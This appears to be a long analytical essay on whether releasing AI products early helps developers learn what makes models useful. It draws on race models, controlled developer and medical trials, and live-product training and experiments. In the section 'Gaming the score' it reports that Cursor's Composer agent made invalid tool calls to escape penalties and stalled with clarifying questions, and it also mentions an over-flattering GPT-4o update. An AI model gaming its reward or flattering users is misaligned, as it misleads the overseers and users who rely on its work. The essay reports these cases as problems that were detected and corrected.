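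In a simple model, a careful team and a careless team compete for a market worth 4 per round. Precautions cost the careful team 1, and the careless team moves 1.5 times as fast. If nobody ever detects carelessness, the careless team earns 2.4 per round and the careful team earns 0.6. The careful team earns more once the chance of exposure passes 37.5%. Releasing products could therefore reward care where users can recognise carelessness. Engineers will soon notice if an assistant breaks their software, but they may never notice weak protection against a misuse that none of them attempts.

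A large prize for finishing first makes it harder for teams to keep taking precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two teams that must either always take precautions or never take them. If the chance that skipping precautions ends in disaster is below about 51%, the only equilibrium is for both teams to skip them. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to take them. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria, so each team's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

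Revenue from released products also pays for the next AI model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. So if income from early products supplies those resources, the model gives a clear reason to expect early release to speed up the race. Spreading the same total resources over more firms, in the same model, shifts effort from safety to speed and increases the risk.

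A successful product shows rivals which idea worked, so they can skip the failures that came before it and narrow the developer's lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a narrower lead can make disaster much more likely. But the developer's usage logs stay private, and what it learns from them could widen its lead. A launch may also discourage competitors. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists signalling strength and driving out cautious rivals among the reasons a firm might reveal a partial success.

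Whether holding back a release reduces the danger depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, it comes entirely from developing the technology, so a company that trained ever stronger models and never sold one would create as much risk as a company that sold them all. Delaying a launch would help only if it slowed development, perhaps by cutting revenue. This race to train fits the risk of losing control of a system inside the laboratory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses a race to release, in which states may deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks, and this fits the risk of misuse by customers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind holds off deploying unless it catches up.

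### Sudden jumps

OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adjust is one reply to the race models. If a developer stops releasing models for two years but keeps training them, its next launch exposes the public to two years of progress at once, and schools, security teams and lawmakers have had no practice with the models in between. If laboratories keep racing whether or not they release models, steady release at least breaks the change into smaller steps.

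The argument that regular releases help institutions adapt is weaker if those releases also speed up development. In a simple example, capability grows by 1 unit a month with regular releases and by half a unit without them. After two years, regular releases have brought the public 24 units of change in small steps, while waiting brings 12 all at once. If institutions adapt only to what has been released and can absorb 0.6 units a month, regular releases leave them 9.6 units behind, which is better than the 12 they face after waiting. If they can absorb only 0.4 units a month, regular releases leave them 14.4 units behind, so waiting is better. Waiting also looks better if demonstrations and limited access let institutions prepare before a general release. Regular releases also don't help much when a single new model gains a dangerous ability all at once.

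A long gap between releases would also make it harder to learn what makes a capability useful. Customers would be comparing the new system with one that was two years old, and the developer would have difficulty telling which of the many changes had caused a complaint. Regular use by the developer's own staff would reduce this problem.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides some formal support for keeping the gap between laboratory and public short, though for a different reason. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while knowledge of safety grows at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced model in use is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can tacitly agree to advance only as fast as that knowledge grows, because each expects that if it goes faster, the other will start racing.

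If firms hide new models for a time L before deploying them, and safe development moves at a fraction g of top speed, a firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. When g is one half, a one-year delay allows a lead worth six months of development at top speed. The length of the delay determines whether restraint can last only when the danger is in a middle range, where the delay must be short. Below that range the firms race however short the delay is, and above it restraint can last however long the delay is.

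This favours prompt release as a way of keeping rivals informed. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could get the same benefit by revealing their internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators working within the company.

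## Controlled experiments with users

The race models describe the possible downsides of a release, but not how much a developer would learn from it. Controlled experiments come closer to measuring this. Researchers randomly assign who works with AI, or which tasks allow it, and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a large difference arose merely because better programmers preferred AI or because people saved it for easier work. If benchmark scores were a good guide to usefulness, people given a much higher-scoring model would get much better results.

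### Better scores and faster programmers

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that are now old. Its results come from 243 people, most of them computer science students, who each had 35 minutes to solve short programming problems on a website built for the study. One group worked without AI. Everyone else had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

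People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with the smaller version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, took about 10 seconds longer. People took 64 seconds less with the larger Code Llama, 78 less with GPT-3.5 and 60 less with GPT-4o, though only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. No group finished significantly more tasks than the people without AI.

Better models did tend to help more, so the benchmark was some guide to usefulness. But a big jump in score could bring a small gain in speed, as the chat versions show:

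| Comparison | Higher benchmark score | Faster users (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Code Llama over smaller | 19% | 22.8% (2.8% to 38.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 over larger Code Llama | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2% to 24.6%) |

The intervals are wide, so the larger increase in score may still have produced the larger gain in speed. But a gain close to 85% is very unlikely.

Some of the problems came from HumanEval, the benchmark used for the scores in the table. On problems of that type, people with AI took 11.4% longer than people without it, while on tasks that involved rearranging data they took 26.3% less time. One possible reason is that a benchmark gives the model a full description of the problem. In the study the models received only what users typed, so a programmer had to explain the problem before getting help.

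Mozannar and colleagues also checked how often users accepted suggestions, a proxy measure that companies can easily collect from a live product. Users accepted 5% of the larger Code Llama's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's, although only the larger one appeared to save them time. That difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but a company that relied on it would have chosen the worse model. Whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later was a better guide.

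### METR's trial of experienced developers

Students solving ten-minute puzzles for a $15 gift card work under very different conditions from an engineer repairing her company's billing system. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial much closer to the engineer's situation. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

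Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, each meant to take no more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for that job. The developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, finished 246 jobs between February and June 2025. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

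Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The time included any changes a developer made after a colleague had reviewed the code, so it covers much of the checking and correcting that a benchmark leaves out. Allowing AI made jobs take an estimated 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the estimate corrects for that.

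The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists the researchers consulted had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the jobs that allowed it. A developer who always knew when it would help could have ignored it the rest of the time and been no slower. So the slowdown suggests that developers often misjudged when to use AI, or that they accepted some delay in exchange for easier work. Some said that working with AI took less effort, a benefit that the trial did not count.

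Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said the AI didn't use things they knew about the project but had never written down, which is an example of von Hippel's sticky information. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well.

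Sixteen people on mature projects are a narrow sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal. Inexperience with the tools may also explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the one participant who had already used Cursor for more than 50 hours was 38% faster with AI. But that is only one person, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor before and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

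The trial also shows how much results depend on the tasks researchers choose. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task probably similar to many examples in the model's training data. An experiment with real people can mislead in the same way as a benchmark if the task is artificial.

Cursor was already on sale when the trial began, and developers tended to keep using it, so its maker could have looked at the usage logs and concluded that customers were satisfied. User complaints would not have revealed the slowdown either, because users thought they were faster. Detecting it required random assignment and timed work.

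### Why METR had to change the design

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole job while the developer does something else. Its February report (METR, 2026) covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
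|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's figures show the original group's estimate changing from a slowdown to a speed-up, although both new confidence intervals include zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, instead describes that estimate as essentially unchanged.

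METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

A trial can understate AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI is good at. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts 30 of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other 70, saving 22.5% of her time overall. If she withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from the trial, the measured saving falls to 9.4%.

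The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. It was also hard to time people who worked on something else while an agent ran, and one developer finished none of the tasks he was assigned to do without AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

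The redesigns METR is considering also have drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules, but they would cost more per hour of work. If METR chose the tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the work would be more artificial. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop them from picking tasks, but even more of the developers keenest to use AI would stay away.

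The best time to measure whether a kind of tool helps is before it spreads, which complicates a company's decision about when to release. Once people depend on the tool, it becomes hard to find anyone who will work without it. Developers can still compare a new assistant with an old one, because nobody in such a trial has to give up AI. But a company could make each version better than the last without ever finding out how much its assistants help compared with working without AI.

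METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent claimed to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on how the question was worded, and to work three times as fast. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI leads people to take on tasks that are quick but matter little. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, although her project hardly needs it.

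There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with the most to say about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

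### What would settle the dispute with Anthropic

Amodei was responding to METR's 2025 trial when he called the gain inside Anthropic "unambiguous". He told Patel that the company sees the results every few months when it launches a model, and that it would not worry about competitors using its tools if the tools were secretly slowing people down. Patel asked why the leading companies then keep overtaking each other instead of the one with the best coding model pulling ahead. Amodei said the advantage had been too small to matter six months earlier and was only starting to build up.

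He estimates a speed-up of 15 to 20%. If that applied to individual tasks, they would take 13 to 17% less time. The interval for METR's returning developers includes that whole range, and the interval for its new recruits includes the lower part, so the follow-up doesn't contradict his estimate. His figure is well below what METR's survey respondents claimed for themselves.

His confidence isn't well supported. A launch schedule also depends on how many chips and researchers a company has and whether its ideas work, so it can't reveal a 15% change in how fast engineers work. The fear of competitors shows only what Anthropic believes about its tools. *Vibe Coding* mentions an internal study in which Anthropic's employees reported a large gain and merged more code changes per day, but notes that such figures measure the volume of output, which can grow without any rise in productivity.

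Anthropic could settle the question with a trial among its own engineers. An interval usually narrows with the square root of the amount of data, so a trial with about 420 developers, nine times METR's 47 new recruits, would shrink the interval from 24 percentage points to about 8, enough to tell a 15% saving from no saving. At METR's rate, each engineer would do about 14 tasks, half of them without AI. If AI makes engineers 20% faster, all 14 would take about 10% longer in total than if everyone had used it throughout. That seems manageable for a company that had many hundreds of its own staff using Claude Code.

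An employer also has an advantage over METR because it can assign tasks and require people to finish them. It would need to decide in advance how to measure success and count the repairs the code needs weeks later. To capture effects on whole teams, such as a growing pile of code to review, it would have to assign entire teams to work with or without AI, which would take longer. METR also suggests a smaller test. Its survey respondents said they would typically give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, and METR proposes asking such questions again while actually taking the tools away from some respondents.

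All of this would happen during internal use. The outcome would show whether Anthropic's staff can trust their impressions, which Amodei relies on in his case for learning from daily use.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

At the time of the 2025 trial, the best models could solve roughly 40 to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults and requests from open-source projects. This was one reason the slowdown surprised people. The benchmark uses automated tests to check each patch a model writes, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, require more than passing those tests.

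METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of this rate, so a model would score 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its patches.

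With this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Many of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem.

The engineer with the billing system had a similar complaint, and METR found the problem without a product launch. The patches came from another organisation's earlier benchmark runs, and METR needed only four reviewers, paid by the hour. A developer could do the same with a model it had never shown to anyone outside the company.

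Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that a project's tests may reject a correct repair because they check for one particular solution. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems.

A larger limitation of the study is that each model had only one attempt. An engineer who disliked a patch would normally tell the assistant what to change, and it might fix the code in a minute or need an hour of further correction. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The usefulness of a rejected patch depends on that exchange, which a reviewer can't observe by reading finished code.

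### Medical advice from a model

The same gap can occur outside programming, and in medicine it can be much wider. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations, such as having a severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that could explain their symptoms and choose what care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each.

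Researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people without a model used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another AI model played the patient.

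| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used their own sources did about as well at choosing medical care as people who used a model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

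Bean and colleagues read the conversations and found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of them, compared with about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left important details out of their first message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later.

People were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were right, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

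Across scenarios, the models' scores on medical licensing exam questions had almost no relationship to how well people did when using them. On 236 questions about the same conditions, a model could score over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of the people using it got the answer right.

The simulated patients were little better as a guide to how real people would do. When they scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher at choosing care, and no higher or slightly lower at naming conditions. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly, since in most scenarios either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend simulated users as one way to make evaluation practical, but this result is a reason to check any such simulation against real people first.

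The participants were not ill, and someone frightened by a real headache might describe it better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher exam scores will lead to better results for patients. They advise developers to test such systems on a wide range of real users before releasing them to the public.

### How much the experiments owed to public products

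The experiments are strong evidence that benchmarks miss a good deal of what makes a system useful. Arguments for early release often use them that way. But they are themselves research, so they also count against the claim that research cannot find these things. Most of them needed very little from a public product:

| Experiment | What people used | What it owed to public release |
|---|---|---|
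| Mozannar and colleagues | A website made for the study | Outside access to the models; GPT-4o joined late, once OpenAI had released it |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, with training from METR | A finished tool that some participants already knew |
| METR's follow-up | Current tools, including coding agents | The tools themselves, but also participants who refused to give them up |
| METR's merge study | Nothing; they reviewed finished patches | Outside access to the models |
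| Bean and colleagues | A chat page made for the study | Outside access to the models |

Outside researchers can only study models they can access, so all of this work came after release. A developer can study its own model months before anyone else. But a mature product such as Cursor is harder to reproduce in advance, because its maker improved it with the help of paying customers. A trial of a rough early version might show a slowdown that a few months of ordinary corrections would remove.

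Controlled experiments with users can be quick and inexpensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Their results did not appear in a journal until February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones in the study, but a developer running its own trial would have had the results in October 2024.

The experiments are weaker at finding things nobody was looking for. Bean and colleagues chose the ten medical situations that people asked about, so they could not learn what the same people would have asked a chatbot if they had used it on their own for a month. METR let developers choose their own tasks, but the developers had to describe each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. They were therefore unlikely to include work they would attempt only with AI.

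## Usage logs and experiments on live products

Users of a live product choose their own tasks, including ones they would never attempt without AI, and the developer can record all of them. The developer can also test a change on thousands of people while they do their own work. Either advantage would be hard to match in a six-week study. But usage logs contain only what people did with a system, so the developer still has to work out whether it helped them.

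### From a keystroke to a score

A code-completion assistant shows a suggestion in grey while a programmer types. She presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing, and the software records her choice. It may also check later whether she edited or deleted the code she accepted. The company turns these records into a score, which it uses to choose between versions of the model or to train the next one.

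A count of accepted suggestions depends on how acceptance is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from an open-source project, describes a coding plugin that reports a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. The plugin would therefore report a rejection even if a programmer accepted a long suggestion after checking it for twelve seconds.

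GitHub originally built its Copilot assistant to maximise the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and that developers told the company this wasn't what they needed. Suppose one version makes 100 suggestions of 5 characters and users accept 40, while another makes 100 suggestions of 40 characters and users accept 25. The first version has the higher acceptance rate but supplies only 200 characters, compared with 1,000 from the second. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. An early attempt to train for better suggestions produced long completions padded with comments, so the company had to penalise that padding.

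Before an online experiment, GitHub runs a new model on code with automatic tests, has another AI model grade it, and lets its own developers and outside partners compare it with other models in their daily work. Much of what the company learns therefore comes from internal use and limited access. GitHub doesn't report how often a model passes those stages and then fails with the public, which would show what general release adds.

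### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor, the code editor in METR's 2025 trial, trains a model directly on its users' choices. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how this works for Tab, its code-completion model. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the model to earn more. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

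0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does better to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Each round of training changes the model in the direction that raises its average reward, J:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) × R]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability of the model taking that action in that state, R is the reward, and E is the average over many cases. The update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised actions less likely. The formula works only with actions taken by the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect new reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours.

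Cursor's finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users mainly gained fewer interruptions. If they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would have accepted about 25 of the new model's 79, and rejected about 54 instead of 75. This probably made the model more useful, but Cursor published no figures on whether programmers finished their work sooner.

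Cursor could hardly have collected this much data from its own staff. If we guess that a programmer triggers 4,000 requests in a working day, 500 employees would need 200 working days to produce as many requests as Cursor's users produce in one day.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work, and that models of users introduce errors. Bean and colleagues' finding that simulated patients behaved unlike real people supports this.

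Cursor updates its Composer model in rounds of about five hours. In each round, it collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from people using Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks that its benchmark scores have not dropped much, and releases it. In online experiments, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

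These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. But Jackson and colleagues say that users' reactions are so noisy that training needs large batches of them to make progress. This is good evidence that wide use can improve a product in ways that fifty testers could not. It is weaker evidence that the first version had to reach the public early, since Cursor could have begun this training whenever it had enough users.

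### Gaming the score

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A second problem was harder to spot. The reward depended partly on the quality of the agent's edits, and the agent received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions. Such questions are often helpful, but the agent had no incentive to stop asking them under this reward, and it would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

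Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because satisfying people who need to finish their work is harder than scoring well on a benchmark. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want. It did not in the case of the clarifying questions. They credit monitoring with discovering that problem and do not mention user complaints. Users may also approve of behaviour that is bad for them, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because the model had become too flattering.

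Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. The reward therefore can't reflect a fault that appears three weeks later, and it probably leaves out most of the time a colleague spends reviewing the code. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users judging the complete result. That feedback should be more informative, but there will be less of it.

### How often experts pick the right change

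An online experiment is a more reliable way to use live data, because it assigns users to versions at random. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes how the company chooses a measure of success, shows some users the old version and others the new one, and compares the results.

Two Microsoft experiments show how poor expert judgement can be. Before the company tested six designs for a property-search box, 21 people guessed which would win. Three were right, and random guessing would have produced three or four. In the other experiment, a marketing team expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day by adding three offers to the home page of MSN, Microsoft's web portal. Microsoft tried this on 5% of US visitors for 12 days. Clicks fell by 0.35%, and the lost clicks were worth more than the offers would have brought in.

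Figures from other companies are similar. Microsoft's search business, Bing, reported in 2013 that fewer than a third of ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that the share was lower still for Bing itself. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) lists failure rates of about 90% at Netflix and Booking.com and as high as 96.1% at Google. The testing company AB Tasty reports that 20 of 250 changes to Airbnb's search succeeded. Somebody had thought each of these ideas worth building. Given these rates, the one-in-three chance of success in the earlier worked example looks reasonable, and may be too high for a mature product.

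As Stitch Fix points out, companies test only a tiny share of their ideas, probably those that suit this sort of experiment. Experiments also can't show the value of an idea that nobody tests. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) describe a proposal to change how Bing displayed ad headlines, which sat unused for more than six months because managers rated it a low priority. It reached users only because an engineer saw how little code it needed.

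The success rates show that experts' opinions are a poor substitute for a live trial, but a developer can also do research with users before release. Usability researchers had long recommended labelling buttons with action words. When Microsoft replaced a magnifying glass icon with the word "Search", searches rose by 1.23%. Earlier research had predicted an increase, and the experiment measured its size.

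Live products are far better at measuring small effects. A trial like METR's follow-up would need roughly 1,700 people to tell a 2% saving from no saving. A company that makes fifty improvements of 1% each can end up with a much better product, but it needs thousands of users to tell those changes from the ones that did nothing.

The company still has to choose a measure, and may choose one that suits itself. Kohavi and colleagues found that Microsoft could cut the minimum time between video advertisements from 180 seconds to 90 and earn significantly more, because users were "not sensitive" to the difference. Microsoft made the change, but viewers may have been less happy with the service even though they kept watching.

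### Rankings inside a working editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models while programmers did their own work. Its free extension for a popular code editor shows two completions from different models, and the user accepts one or ignores both. The extension puts the completions in random order and waits until both are ready, so neither position nor speed should decide the vote. Over three months, it served 4.5 million suggestions to 1,642 users, who cast 11,604 votes.

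Chi and colleagues gave each model a strength, β, such that the chance of model i beating model j is

e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

A model whose β is 0.4 higher than another's would win about 60% of the votes between them. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking by β had correlations of 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 with three coding benchmarks, and 0.62 with the ranking for programming questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Smaller models tended to rank higher on the benchmarks than they did with users.

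The comparison covers only ten models, so it is weak evidence of a serious failure of the benchmarks. With so few models, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.65 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so even the 0.62 could be due to chance. Five of the models were also roughly equal in strength, so their order is uncertain.

Users wrote in 103 programming languages, and most suggestions had to fill a gap in existing code, whereas many benchmarks ask for a complete solution to a short puzzle. Some chat models were almost unusable for filling gaps, mainly because they repeated nearby code or formatted their answers wrongly. But Chi and colleagues found this problem in preliminary experiments, and once they knew what kind of task to test, a fixed benchmark made for the purpose was very useful for reducing it. They had the models repeat some of the surrounding code and then removed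 it automatically, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%.

Votes are also a proxy measure. Half of the users' votes came within seven seconds, which is too short to find out whether the code works. *BigCodeArena* (2025) argues that people often can't tell which of two programs is better by reading them. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. Both versions looked reasonable, but running them showed that only one worked well.

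A developer could run the same kind of comparison under limited access, because it could recruit 1,642 users. It would learn which model programmers prefer in their own editors, and could ask some of them weeks later what had happened to the code.

### Uses nobody planned

Amodei argues for letting a thousand programmers experiment because they find uses the developer would never have guessed. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) agree in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that new uses may emerge after deployment. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and soon withdrew after users got it to post abuse.

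*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that gave its developers unlimited access to AI coding tools. After they began using AI, engineers submitted between 27% and 42% more pull requests (sets of code changes for colleagues to review), depending on seniority. Surprisingly, managers submitted about 86% more. He and colleagues suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute again.

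A trial that recruited only full-time programmers would have missed the managers. But one customer's records were enough to reveal them, so a vendor could have found them under limited access. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence of a wider change. It examined more than 30 million saved code changes and suggests that programmers who use AI may move more readily into unfamiliar areas of software.

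Someone still has to notice an unplanned use. A company's average acceptance rate combines managers with engineers, so the developer would have to separate users by role or read their requests to see the new use. Even then, the logs would not show whether writing code was a good use of a manager's time.

### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

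AI was probably responsible for much of this, but how much is uncertain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that AI use at the level reached by April 2026 increased output by 46%. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues believe these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

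He and colleagues found that the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though pull requests were the official target and developers could have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than the total count. The researchers conclude that the developers weren't simply gaming the measure, but say that none of their checks shows the value of the added code.

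The count also left out costs. Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, more than a tenfold increase per pull request. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company coped mostly by having AI do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
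| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

If those shares apply to the same months as the totals, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review.

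The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These results are reassuring about obvious faults, but they are weak evidence about whether the team understands working code well enough to change it next year.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks AI's effect from lines of code to finished software. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and compares each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

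| Stage | Code completion | Agents working alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30% with code completion, these agents and autonomous agents combined. A company that judged its assistant by lines of code would greatly overestimate its effect on finished software.

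Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. People still have to review changes and decide when software is ready, so extra code soon stops helping. Let x be the amount arriving from the previous stage and y the amount leaving, both as multiples of their level before AI. With human effort unchanged, a standard formula using the values they estimate is

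y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

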